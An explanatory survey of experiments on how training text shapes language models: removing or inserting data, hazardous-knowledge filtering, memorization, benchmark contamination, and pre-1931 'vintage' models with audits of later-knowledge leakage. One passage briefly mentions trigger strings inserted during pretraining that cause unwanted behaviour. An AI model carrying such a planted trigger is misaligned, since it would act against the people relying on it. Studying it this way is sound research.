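| Plural amounts treated as a single unit | "a few plums", "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large |
| Enough text to make adjectives and numerals equally common after "a" | | 571,874 | Large |
| Random text, as a control | | 571,874 | Small |

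The construction was 36.5% less likely on average under models trained without phrases that treat a plural amount as a unit. This makes grammatical sense, since "a few days" also puts "a" before a plural. The result for adjectives and numerals may have a simpler explanation. Adjectives follow "a" almost 15 times as often as numerals do, so "a beautiful five" looks more normal than "a five beautiful", and even the models that count four-word sequences were sensitive to this difference.

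The variety of the direct examples matters as well as their number. Misra and Mahowald also trained models on two halves of the 2,448 examples, one with varied words and one with more repetitive ones. The models generally learned the construction better from the varied half.

### Direct and indirect evidence

A translation pair is direct evidence of how to translate, because it shows the task and a correct result. The phrase "a few days" is indirect evidence for the construction in "a beautiful five days", because a model can infer part of that construction from it. For the baker's problem, semantic duplicates would be direct evidence, and lessons on division would be indirect evidence.

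If a model succeeds without direct examples, how impressive this is depends on how similar the remaining training text is to the examples that were removed. "A few days" is similar to "a beautiful five days", so a test in which the most similar remaining text was much less alike would show more about the model's ability to generalize.

Removing text can also make it look less important than it is. If either of two kinds of text is enough to teach an ability, removing only one will change very little, and researchers have to remove both to see that the model needed at least one of them. The grammar experiment came close to this pattern. Removing the related phrases had a large effect when the corpus had no direct examples, but usually a small one when it did. The 8-billion-parameter translation model may be another case, since it had plenty of other bilingual text to learn from.

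### Removing a whole subject

Developers also remove text about hazardous subjects so that their models know less about those subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that leading developers increasingly do this, and that it is hard to label so much text accurately. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the method on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. They filtered out text related to a hazardous area of biology and trained a comparison model on the unfiltered corpus.

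A keyword search flagged fewer than 10% of the documents, and a small classifier could then check those. Together, the two steps used less than 1% of the computation that training required. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main corpus. Models trained on the filtered text went through it slightly more than once, so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

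The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous subject, but O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in general knowledge outside biology, in everyday physical reasoning or in reading comprehension. The models could still use information on the subject if a prompt supplied it.

The keyword filter also removed a lot of harmless text. In the last phase of pretraining it flagged 9.4% of the documents, while the version that used the classifier removed only 5.0%. Part of the change in the models may therefore come from losing ordinary biology text, and the tests of unrelated abilities would not show this.

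Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, looked more closely at the effect on neighbouring subjects. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. These models did slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology and no worse in other subjects. At predicting medical text, the largest model was only as good as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When the researchers removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

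Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, whereas the PaLM experiment found a smaller effect at the larger size. The two results are hard to compare because one measures computation and the other translation scores, and because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, while Briakou's team did not. If the difference is real, a plausible reason is that a model can work out much of translation from separate texts in two languages, but can't work out the name of the right drug from texts that never mention it. Similarly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to limit broad domains of knowledge more effectively than narrower behaviours.

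### Inserting known doses: Hubble

Researchers who add text do not have to find every example of it in a huge corpus. They know how much they added and only have to make sure the corpus did not already contain it. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to study what models memorize. Its eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two corpora (100 billion and 500 billion tokens) and two conditions (with and without inserted text).

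The inserted material included passages from books and Wikipedia, questions and answers from well-known tests, chat logs, and biographies of invented people with details such as a birthplace and an e-mail address. The researchers first deleted 7,540 documents that matched any of this material. They then randomly chose how often each text would appear, usually 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Together, the copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

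If a model trained on an ordinary corpus can recite a sentence that appears 50 times on the web, the cause may be the repetition or how easy the sentence is to predict. Hubble assigns the number of copies at random, so texts with 64 copies are on average no easier to predict than those with none, and a difference between the groups must come from the copies. The models without inserted text provide a second comparison.

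Models trained on the larger corpus memorized less from the same number of copies on nearly all tasks. Sixteen copies amount to about one copy per 6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and one per 31 billion in the larger. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on a text's frequency relative to corpus size, and they recommend using larger corpora to dilute sensitive text. The experiment used only two corpus sizes, so it shows the direction of the effect but not whether relative frequency alone determines it. The 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies than the smaller models to memorize a text.

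The timing of the copies mattered too. In six further runs with the smaller model, the researchers inserted the texts only during one half or one quarter of training. If the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. If they came in the last quarter, it had memorized more than a model trained with copies spread throughout. Heavily repeated text may be harder to forget. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's contamination experiment, questions repeated 144 times early in training still had a measurable effect at the end.

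### What the inserted test questions did

In the Hubble models trained on the smaller corpus, a single copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of the tests. But the models hardly improved on other questions from the same tests, and they got worse on WinoGrande, which asks a model to choose the right word for a gap. When the researchers inserted WinoGrande questions as multiple choice, the models did no better at filling the gap instead, and accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. Inserting paraphrases of questions from the exam benchmark MMLU did not help the models answer the originals.

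This seems to contradict the Olmo 3 experiments, in which training on duplicates of half of a benchmark also raised the score on the other half. But Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model on many examples with worked solutions, while the Hubble questions were scattered through pretraining and had only bare answers. Contamination may therefore raise scores on individual questions or on a whole benchmark, depending on the form of the text and when in training it appears. Neither experiment tested duplicates with explanations scattered through pretraining, which are probably common in real corpora.

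Paraphrases worked better for facts. Models trained on differently worded versions of the biographies could still supply details about the people in them. When the prompt gave only a name, the larger model supplied these details better after training on many paraphrases than on the same number of exact copies. An exact copy may teach the model a fixed sequence of words, which helps little when a question begins differently.

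The inserted texts are also useful to auditors, who need texts known to be in the training data to calibrate a detector. For MMLU questions that appeared once in the larger corpus, the best of four membership inference methods reached an AUC of 0.58 on the 8-billion-parameter model. For questions that appeared 64 times, all four methods exceeded 0.99.

Putting so many kinds of text into one corpus could have distorted the results if, for example, memorizing the biographies had affected how the model handled the test questions. Wei and colleagues therefore trained three small models, adding only the copyright-related texts to the first one's corpus, only the personal information to the second's and only the test sets to the third's. Each behaved like the main model on its own kind of text.

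### Ten experiments in one training run

Hubble required about 200,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, which few research groups can afford. Bordt and Pawelczyk tried to reduce the computation per experiment by running ten experiments in a single training run. Their main model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens, which took 15 days on eight H100 processors. The ten experiments together changed 1.8% of the corpus. The changes included the contaminated benchmarks and school mathematics problems described in the first section, trigger strings that cause unwanted behavior, and facts about invented entities.

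The comparison model was an existing OLMo 2 model that had the same starting values and was trained on the same texts in the same order, apart from the changes. On 10,000 test questions that were not part of any experiment, the two models scored 55.15% and 55.51%, so the changes had little effect on general performance.

The experiment with invented facts set a target result and varied the amount of text to reach it, which is the reverse of the usual procedure. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured the probability that the model assigned to the correct answers to questions about four invented texts. If the probability was below a rising target, the program inserted more paraphrases of the texts in the next phase, and if it was above, fewer. By the end, the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. This took 26 million tokens, or about 0.003% of the corpus for each text. Other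 texts might need a different share, since a small language model wrote the paraphrases and they may have been less informative than natural text.

The obvious risk of a joint run is that one experiment changes the result of another. Bordt and Pawelczyk define independence as follows. Let $Y_i^S$ be the result of experiment i when the run contains the set of experiments S. The experiments are independent if, for every experiment i and every set T of other experiments,

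$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \overset{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\}\cup T}$$

The sign in the middle means that both sides have the same probability distribution. If they do, one run with all the experiments and one with none are enough to estimate every effect.

Checking the definition directly would take a separate run for every combination, and ten experiments have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The researchers instead devised a short test, continual pretraining dependence testing:

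1. Take a partly trained model and train it for another 100 steps, replacing about 1% of the data with the material of a single experiment.
2. Measure the results of all the experiments, including those whose material the model has not just seen.
3. Repeat this for each experiment, starting from the same partly trained model.
4. Do it once more with the material of all the experiments together.

If the material of one experiment changes the result of another, the two are not independent.

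Bordt and Pawelczyk applied the test to ordinary benchmarks to see whether it could detect such links. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised the score on its harder counterpart ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. When they applied the test to the experiments themselves, they found no significant effect of one on another. This is good evidence against strong interference, but 100 steps may be too few to reveal small or slow effects. Runs with one experiment at a time can also miss effects that arise only from a combination, although the final run with all the experiments together might show some of them.

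Five of the ten experiments provide further support. They repeated earlier studies by other researchers or by Bordt himself, and all five produced the same patterns as the original, separate runs. The effects sometimes differed in size, which could be due to the different models.

The test does not work for removals. One of the ten experiments removed 1,000 passages that the comparison model had memorized, many of them software licences and other standard text. A partly trained model has already seen these passages, and 100 steps without them will not make it forget them. The full training run therefore had to go ahead without this check. The resulting model still completed most of the removed passages word for word.

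### A known dose in an unknown corpus

These designs identify the effect of a known dose d in a particular corpus. If R is the rest of the corpus, the effect is

$$\tau(d) = Y(d, R) - Y(0, R)$$

The subtraction does not explain the starting value Y(0, R). Suppose a model solves the baker's problem in 40% of attempts with no inserted copies and in 90% with 16 copies. The copies account for 50 percentage points. The other 40 might come from the problem about pupils at their tables, from lessons on division, or from a paraphrase that nobody found. In Hubble, a text with "zero copies" may still have had very similar texts in the corpus, since the researchers removed only the matches they found.

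Adding or removing one kind of text is enough to measure how much that text adds to what a model learns from the rest of the corpus. To study what a model can do without help from the rest of the corpus, researchers have to control that text as well. Li and colleagues attempted this by restricting their whole corpus to primary-school material.

The size of the effect also depends on R. If the corpus were full of similar problems and the model already succeeded in 85% of attempts, the same 16 copies could add at most 15 percentage points. The effect that Wei and colleagues measured in their web corpus may therefore differ in another corpus of the same size, even at the same dose.

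These results are even harder to apply to current models, which have more parameters and more training text. In Hubble, larger models memorized more at the same dose, and Bordt and Pawelczyk also found that contamination affected larger models more strongly. But a larger corpus dilutes each copy, and the K2 corpus, at 22 trillion tokens, is 44 times Hubble's maximum. Model size and corpus size therefore work in opposite directions, and neither set of experiments comes close enough to current sizes to show which has the stronger effect.

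## A model trained only on text from before 1931: talkie

One simple way to restrict a whole corpus is to leave out everything published after a certain date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie-1930-13b, a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They call it a "vintage" language model, a phrase they take from the AI researcher Owain Evans. They also trained a twin model on modern web text.

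The developers released both models for anyone to download in April 2026, but they did not release the corpus. In the blog post *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) hoped that they would publish the training data too, since the texts are out of copyright. Without the data, outsiders have to judge the corpus by how the models behave.

### Why the end of 1930

Levine and colleagues chose the date because works published up to the end of 1930 are now in the public domain in the United States. The corpus consists of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The developers used almost entirely English text because checking the data requires close familiarity with the documents, and English is their native language.

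Filtering by date also has scientific advantages. It requires only the correct date of each text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had to judge what each document was about to filter out hazardous biology. A date rule excludes every later benchmark, along with all translations, paraphrases and discussions of its questions, and all text written by other language models. It also covers tests that nobody has written yet, so a new test remains unseen by talkie after it is published, unless someone trains the model further.

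Levine and colleagues call such models "contamination-free by construction", but their filter missed some later text, and talkie's output reflects Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War. Even a perfect filter would keep older texts that teach the skills a modern test measures. A school arithmetic book from 1900 may well contain a problem about a baker who packs rolls into boxes and sells them for pence, which would be a semantic duplicate of the baker's problem. A cutoff date therefore protects best in subjects that did not exist at the time, such as computer programming.

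### How the cutoff shows in the model's predictions

To test whether the cutoff had an effect, Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and measured how surprising each was to talkie, in bits per byte. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The descriptions all come from the same feature, so a change in writing style is unlikely to explain the rise. The rise may have been less clear for the 1930s because events of that decade probably had more in common with talkie's training text, and because some text about them had leaked into the corpus.

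*A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which describes another historical model, includes an outside measurement of talkie's cutoff. Talkie's surprise was 1.138 bits per byte on text from before its cutoff and 1.605 on later text, an increase of 41%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model with a cutoff in 2023, the increase was 42%. By this measure, talkie's cutoff is about as visible as an ordinary model's. The comparison is rough because texts from before and after 1930 don't differ in the same ways as texts from before and after 2023.

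A cutoff sets only the latest date in a corpus and does not give the model the outlook of that year. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026* reports that talkie, when asked about the world in 2026, predicted steamships that would connect London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days. Much of the corpus is older than 1930, and the model may draw on any of it.

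### Learning Python from a few examples

The corpus contains no modern programming, apart from anything that leaked in, so Levine and colleagues used Python to test how far the model could go beyond its training text. Python dates from 1991, and the first electronic digital computers from around 1940. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short exercises that each give a function's name and a description of what it should do. The model has to write the code, and software runs it to check whether it works.

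The prompt also contained several randomly chosen Python functions as examples. A model that has never seen the language has to work out its notation from these. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct. This is a generous rule. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of solving the problem is

$$1-(1-q)^{100}$$

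A model that has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, it will still solve the problem about 10% of the time.

The researchers tested pairs of models trained with increasing amounts of computation. The two models in each pair had the same design, but one was trained on text from before 1931 and the other on web text. The models trained on the older text did far worse, which is unsurprising because the web text included code, but their scores rose slowly and steadily with more training computation.

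All the correct solutions were either simple one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt. A rising score alone therefore does not show whether larger models understand more of the notation or copy more accurately and vary their copies more usefully.

### What a plus changed to a minus proves

The most interesting solution concerns a cipher that moves every letter five places along the alphabet. The prompt contained the complete encoding function, and the model had to write the decoding function. Talkie reproduced the encoding line with one character changed. The part that differs is:

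```
encode:  (ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26
decode:  (ord(ch) - 5 - ord("a")) % 26
```

In Python, `ord` gives a character's number, so subtracting the number of "a" gives a letter's position in the alphabet, counting from 0. The `%` operator gives the remainder after a division, which makes the alphabet start again after "z". The letter "x" has position 23. Adding 5 gives 28, and the remainder after dividing by 26 is 2, so "x" becomes "c". To decode "c", the program subtracts 5 from 2 to get −3. In Python, `-3 % 26` is 23, the position of "x".

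Levine and colleagues write that this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions, which are functions that undo other functions. This is a reasonable interpretation, because the model changed the sign that had to change and left everything else alone. However, with 100 attempts, a model could also find the answer by making random changes to a copy. If a model usually copies the line exactly, but in 3% of attempts reverses one of its three plus or minus signs at random, each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct. The model then has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts without understanding anything about ciphers.

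The researchers do not report how often talkie changed this sign or how often it changed the others, though both figures would help. They could also repeat the test with a neutral function name and no description. If the model had connected decoding with subtraction, it should then stop preferring the minus. Another useful test would be a function that multiplies by a number, where the inverse requires division.

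If talkie did understand the task, it probably did not have to discover the principle. Julius Caesar used a cipher of this type, and books from before 1931 explain how to read one by counting backwards, and that subtraction undoes addition. Talkie would still have had to recognize this relation in an unfamiliar notation, which it could learn only from a few examples. That would be real generalization, but much less than learning to program.

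### After training on code

A later experiment gave talkie far more programming examples. *talkie-1930-coder*, by ricdomolm on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes fine-tuning talkie on 100,000 transcripts of software agents at work and testing it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in software projects. In five runs on 446 tasks, it solved an average of 4.48%. The web twin, after the same fine-tuning, solved an average of 5.75% in three runs.

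The difference is 1.3 percentage points, or about six tasks. Judging by the variation between runs, its standard error is about 0.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Starting with a modern web corpus gave the twin little or no measurable advantage after this much training on code. But both models failed at least 94% of the tasks, and a test this hard might not reveal a large difference in ability. The result also doesn't show whether a model could program without exposure to programming, because talkie's fine-tuning data included direct demonstrations of such work.

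### Talkie and its modern twin

The twin makes it possible to compare the two corpora on other subjects. According to the release page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the developers provide it for controlled comparisons. It has the same architecture as talkie and used the same amount of training computation, but its text comes from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. A common rule of thumb puts the computation at six operations per parameter and token:

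$$6 \times (13 \times 10^{9}) \times (260 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2 \times 10^{22}$$

With the same number of parameters and the same computation, the two models also processed about the same number of tokens.

Levine and colleagues found that talkie did about as well as its twin on standard tests of basic language understanding and numeracy, but worse on tests of knowledge. This was to be expected, because many of the knowledge questions are about things that happened or became known after 1930. When the researchers dropped these questions, the gap shrank by roughly half.

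To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and 20 of them are about later events. The twin answers 70% of both kinds correctly. Talkie answers 50 of the other 80 correctly and guesses on the 20 about later events, getting five right. Talkie scores 55% and the twin 70%, a gap of 15 points. Without the 20 questions about later events, talkie scores 62.5% and the twin still scores 70%, so the gap is 7.5 points.

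The missing facts can explain the part of the gap that disappears when the questions are dropped, though those questions may also differ from the others in difficulty, as in OpenAI's comparison of clean and flagged questions for GPT-3. The gap on the remaining questions needs another explanation, because their answers existed by 1930.

The near parity in numeracy and language suggests that a model can learn these basic skills about as well from old books and newspapers as from the web. It does not show that talkie learned them without examples, because the old texts include plenty of arithmetic and ordinary prose.

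### What scanning does to the text

The two corpora differ in text quality as well as date. No publisher distributed text digitally in 1930, so every document in talkie's corpus began on paper. Optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns images of pages into text, makes many mistakes with old print. In a scanned copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* that Levine and colleagues show, OCR turned "everything" into "everytliinff" and "emerald green" into "e^merald ^reen".

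They measured the damage by training models on the same old texts in different transcriptions. For the same amount of computation, a model trained on conventional OCR output reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions, averaged over 63 tests. Cleaning the text with simple search-and-replace rules raised this to about 70%. The Oz example shows why these rules recover only part of the loss. Deleting every "^" repairs "emerald" but cannot restore the missing letter in "reen".

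Scanning errors could explain a little or a lot of the gap between talkie and its twin, depending on what the 70% figure means. Levine and colleagues describe it both as performance and as learning efficiency. If it means that training on cleaned scans is worth 70% as much computation as training on human transcriptions, talkie's 2 × 10²² operations would be worth about 1.4 × 10²² on human transcriptions. The researchers compared vintage and modern models over about five powers of ten in computation, and a factor of 1.4 is small on that scale, so scanning errors would probably explain only a small part of the gap. If the figure refers to test scores, they could explain much more.

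Newer text-recognition systems based on language models make fewer mistakes, but the developers found that they sometimes insert modern facts into old documents. The developers are therefore building their own system from historical material and plan to transcribe the corpus again. Until then, restricting the corpus by date lowers the quality of its text. The researchers could test for this effect by adding typical scanning errors to the web text and training another twin on the result.

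Errors also reduce how much text a given number of tokens covers, because a garbled word usually takes more tokens than a correct one. So even if talkie and its twin were trained on the same number of tokens, talkie was probably trained on fewer words.

### Differences in subject and in exposure to tests

Levine and colleagues also suspect that the mix of subjects affects talkie's scores. A corpus of patents, court decisions and newspapers covers different topics from a collection of web pages, even where both could contain the same facts. Many web pages also explain things in short questions and answers, a format similar to a benchmark's. A twin trained on books, newspapers and patents from recent decades would show how much these differences matter.

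Part of the twin's lead over talkie could also come from contamination, since web pages may contain the benchmark questions with their answers and books from before 1931 cannot. In that case, talkie's lower score would be the more accurate measure of ability. Checking this would require searching the twin's training text for the questions, which would involve the same difficulties that Spiesberger and colleagues encountered with Olmo 3.

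Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff. In their study, 240 people interacted with either talkie or GPT-5.5. Afterwards, those who used talkie were less inclined to see the past as more moral than the present. GPT-5.5 is also larger and more fluent, so the cutoff may not be the only reason for the difference. The web twin is a much closer match to talkie in design, but a difference in scores between the two still combines the effects of date, scanning errors, subject mix and exposure to the tests.

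### A test made from old texts

The standard benchmarks favour the twin because they date from the web era. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that favours talkie. It has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, and the correct answers almost always come from those texts. Each question specifies a setting. For example, a model may have to state, in the manner of an American encyclopedia of 1897, what title Philip V held before he became king of Spain (Duke of Anjou).

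For models with public parameters, the researchers calculated the probability of the authentic answer and of several wrong or anachronistic ones. An answer counted as correct if the authentic version was the most probable. They also computed a Brier score, which measures the error in the probabilities, so lower is better. These are some of the results:

| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing to fit a setting | Knowledge and inference | Brier score |
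|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base model | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% | 0.1574 |
| Talkie, chat version | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% | 0.1593 |
| Web twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% | 0.1627 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% | 0.1628 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on old text | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% | 0.1601 |

Here talkie beats its twin in every category. Which model scores higher therefore depends on whether a test resembles the old corpus or the new one, and talkie's lower scores on the standard knowledge tests are not due to a general inability to learn facts.

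However, much of talkie's lead comes from style. The answers to the first two kinds of question are often long, and a modern model may assign a higher probability to a modern-sounding answer even if it makes less sense. The two Qwen rows show how strong this effect is. Fine-tuning Qwen on 14.6 million tokens of old text, about 1/18,000 of the amount in talkie's corpus, raised its score on missing text from 8.6% to 36.2%, almost to talkie's level. Its score on knowledge and inference fell slightly, so talkie's ten-point lead over the twin on those questions is better evidence that its corpus taught it something about the period.

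Even this lead may partly reflect exposure to the test material. Underwood and colleagues started from a random selection of books in Institutional Books, a collection from Harvard's libraries. Levine and colleagues say they drew on the work of the initiative behind that collection, so talkie may have trained on some of the same books, including the answers. The Chronologic team tested four other models for memorization of its books and found none, but it did not test talkie. Models usually retain little from a single copy of an obscure book, so the effect may be small. Still, training only on text from before 1931 excludes modern benchmarks but not the old books used to make some of them. Underwood and colleagues recommend that developers leave the test volumes out of training.

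### Knowing an answer and writing one

The results were very different when the models had to write their own answers. On knowledge questions, talkie's base model scored 20.3 out of 100 and its chat version 22.6, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1. On missing text, the base model scored 1.5 and the chat version 6.3. The chat version did better at writing short passages to fit a setting, scoring 32.9. That was above GPT-4o's 26.0 but far below the 71.7 of GPT-5.6, the best model in that category.

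These scores reflect post-training as well as knowledge. Ordinary post-training data would have taught talkie modern facts and habits, so Levine and colleagues began post-training with exercises drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. Later stages used modern models as judges and conversation partners. Underwood and colleagues found that the chat version seemed to struggle with the complexity of the missing-text questions. A low score may therefore mean that the model did not follow the instructions, even if its training text contained the information needed to answer.

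The comparison with GPT-6 Astra also cannot isolate the effect of the cutoff, because the two models differ in far more than their corpora. Underwood and colleagues did not include the web twin in this part of the test. A version of the twin with the same post-training as talkie would be a fairer comparison.

Restricting the dates did not make talkie reliable at imitating a particular decade either. Its chat version scored 87.7 on a test of how well the style of an answer matched the requested date, compared with 99.3 for GPT-6 Astra. Its answers sounded about 13 years too modern on average. The researchers suggest that this is because publishers issued more books towards the end of the period, so talkie probably trained on more text from those years.

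### The larger model planned for 2026

In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a larger vintage model, which they expected to be about as capable as GPT-3 and hoped to release that summer. It does not appear in later research. In September, Yakura and colleagues still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest historical models, and Underwood and colleagues tested no larger version.

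Levine and colleagues estimate that they could expand the corpus to well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model comparable to the original ChatGPT. That is still small next to the largest modern corpora. The amount of text written before 1931 is fixed, but they can add other languages, find more documents and improve the transcriptions. Training a larger model and its own twin would show whether the slow improvement in Python leads to programs that are more than small edits of the examples.

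## How later knowledge gets into a historical model: TypewriterLM

Talkie's corpus should end in 1930, but the model can produce information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. A cutoff keeps out later text only if the catalogue dates are right and no file contains anything newer than its catalogue date. A restricted corpus therefore needs an audit as much as an ordinary one does.

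*A Language Model from 1913* reports such an audit of TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. The developers trained it for about 2.6 passes over a corpus of 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, the last year before the First World War. Almost 98% of the text comes from Institutional Books, the Harvard collection that Underwood and colleagues also used for their test. The developers also trained their own tokenizer, because an existing one would have had a modern vocabulary. They released the corpus along with the model, so outsiders can search it for the source of a suspicious answer, which they cannot do with talkie.

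### Routes into the corpus

The table combines routes that TypewriterLM's developers, Levine and colleagues and the Polish project *Wieszcz-XIX* describe.

| Route | How later text gets past the date filter |
|---|---|
| Library marks | A library stamps an old book or adds a donor's name, and the scan includes it |
| Web remnants | Scanning services and websites add notices, addresses and bits of code |
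| Later introductions and notes | A newer edition of an old work includes an editor's text |
| Later translations | The catalogue dates the original work, not the translation |
| Misdated files | The catalogue gives the wrong year |
| Serials | The catalogue gives the year in which a journal or series began |
| Machine transcription | A modern text-recognition model inserts facts that are not on the page |

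These routes differ in how much they reveal about later history. A model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes writes "Digitized by Google", which reveals little. An introduction can reveal much more. The next section discusses one example, a translator's foreword to a physics book. A misdated yearbook can contain a whole year of later events.

TypewriterLM's developers wrote rules to delete stamps, web addresses, publishers' addresses and similar additions, which is feasible because these tend to look alike. But a volume from the wrong year is ordinary prose, and no simple pattern distinguishes it from the rest of the corpus.

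### Two leaked facts and their sources

When the developers asked TypewriterLM what year the Republic of Czecho-Slovakia was founded, it answered that the country became a republic on 27 November 1918. They searched the corpus and found a passage about the new state in a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. The series began in 1882, and the filter had assigned that date to every volume.

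The passage gives the date as 18 October, so the model got the year from somewhere but not the day. The developers call the volume only a potential source. To confirm it, they would have to retrain the model without that volume, and other copies of the fact might remain.

In the other, clearer case, the first version of TypewriterLM answered that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 abolished segregation in the United States. The question mentioned the act and segregation but not the year. A model with no later knowledge would more plausibly have given 1866 or 1875, when Congress passed earlier civil rights acts. The likely source is a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, a series that began in 1789. The volume credits Martin Luther King and his movement with the 1964 act. The second version does not give quite the same answer.

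In a third case, the model correctly dated the founding of the International Labour Organization to 1919. The developers have not found the source. They plan a filter that checks dates more closely, but have not reported how many serial volumes from after 1913 the corpus contains.

### Roosevelt in a model from 1930

Levine and colleagues give a similar example for talkie. They asked it who was US president in 1936 and which important laws he had signed. The model named Franklin Roosevelt and three laws of the New Deal, his programme against the Depression. It could have guessed the name, because Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, but it could not have guessed the laws.

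The answer also misdates the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, although Congress passed both in 1933. Leaked knowledge can be as patchy as any other knowledge, so a test that accepts only correct dates will miss some of it. Levine and colleagues attribute the answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier version about half that size in another.

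They had tried to prevent such leaks with a classifier that looked in each document for word sequences from a later period.

### Leakage in post-training

A perfect historical corpus keeps later knowledge out of only the base model. Post-training requires thousands of example answers, and if present-day people or models write them, the answers can introduce knowledge from after the cutoff.

A modern model can influence a historical model without writing any of its answers. Levine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade talkie's answers and trained talkie to produce answers that earned higher grades. The average grade rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but the smaller version of talkie also started to answer in lists, as modern assistants often do.

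One remedy is to filter modern examples by content. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) did this in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* for ChronoGPT, a series of models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. They kept only the examples, about 425,000, that GPT-4.1 classified with full confidence as containing nothing from after 1999. They also argue formally that nothing can leak if every date and every judgement by GPT-4.1 is correct, but acknowledge that neither is certain. This kind of filter also leaves the remaining examples in their modern style.

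TypewriterLM's developers restricted the words themselves. Each answer comes from a passage in the historical corpus and may contain only words from that passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "because". If V(p) is the set of words in passage p and A is the list of function words, an answer y must satisfy

$$\text{words}(y) \subseteq V(p) \cup A$$

Numbers must also appear in the passage. A program checks each answer and discards any that break the rule, with some allowance for word endings and scanning errors.

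Suppose the passage is "The barometer falls before a storm, and the sailor takes in his sails." The answer "When the barometer falls, the sailor takes in his sails" passes. "Low pressure brings a storm" fails because "low", "pressure" and "brings" are not in the passage, although people used all three words long before 1913. The rule controls only vocabulary, so "The sailor takes in his sails before the barometer falls" would also pass, even though the passage does not support it. A modern model could also express a modern idea in old words. If the passage comes from a misdated volume, any later facts in it also pass the check.

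The questions do not have to follow the rule. Claude Opus wrote them for the first 1,000 examples, and people checked them for later knowledge. The developers then trained the base model on these examples to write a question to fit any answer. This produced another 287,860 question-and-answer pairs, after a language model removed incoherent ones. Modern models therefore still affected the training examples, but they had much less influence on the answers.

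The restriction seems to do little harm to performance. On 263 prompts with checkable instructions, the version trained on the larger set did not differ significantly from talkie's chat version on three of four measures, though a test of this size could miss a moderate difference. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used the same rule for another series of yearly models. Post-training a rival series on the *DatedGPT* examples gave an average benchmark score of 44.0%, compared with 40.3% for the rival's own post-training.

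### Surprise before and after 1913

To test whether the cutoff had held, TypewriterLM's developers collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. They began with a surprise test like the one for talkie. The model receives the words "What do you think about the following event:", then a description of the event and its year. Only the description and the year count towards the score:

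$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\ln p(\text{description and year})}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

If the text has 60 bytes and the negative natural logarithm of its probability is 52, the score is 52 / (0.693 × 60), or 1.25 bits per byte.

Averaged by decade, TypewriterLM's surprise starts to rise around the cutoff and then stays higher. The base model averages 1.235 bits per byte for events up to 1913 and 1.604 for later ones, an increase of 30%. The modern model Llama 3.1 8B shows no such rise in the twentieth century, so the later descriptions are not simply harder to predict. (The rise after Llama's own cutoff comes from only 38 events.)

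The test shows that most later events are unfamiliar to the model, but an average is a poor way to find a few exceptions. Suppose 1% of the later events had leaked and become as familiar as the earlier ones. The later average would fall by only

$$0.01 \times (1.604 - 1.235) \approx 0.004$$

Nobody would notice such a change in a graph by decade.

### Asking about each event

The developers therefore also described the events to the models one at a time and asked them to explain each event and give its year. They left out 196 events whose descriptions contained a year. They tested the other 2,148 questions on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern model, and kept the 1,744 that it answered correctly.

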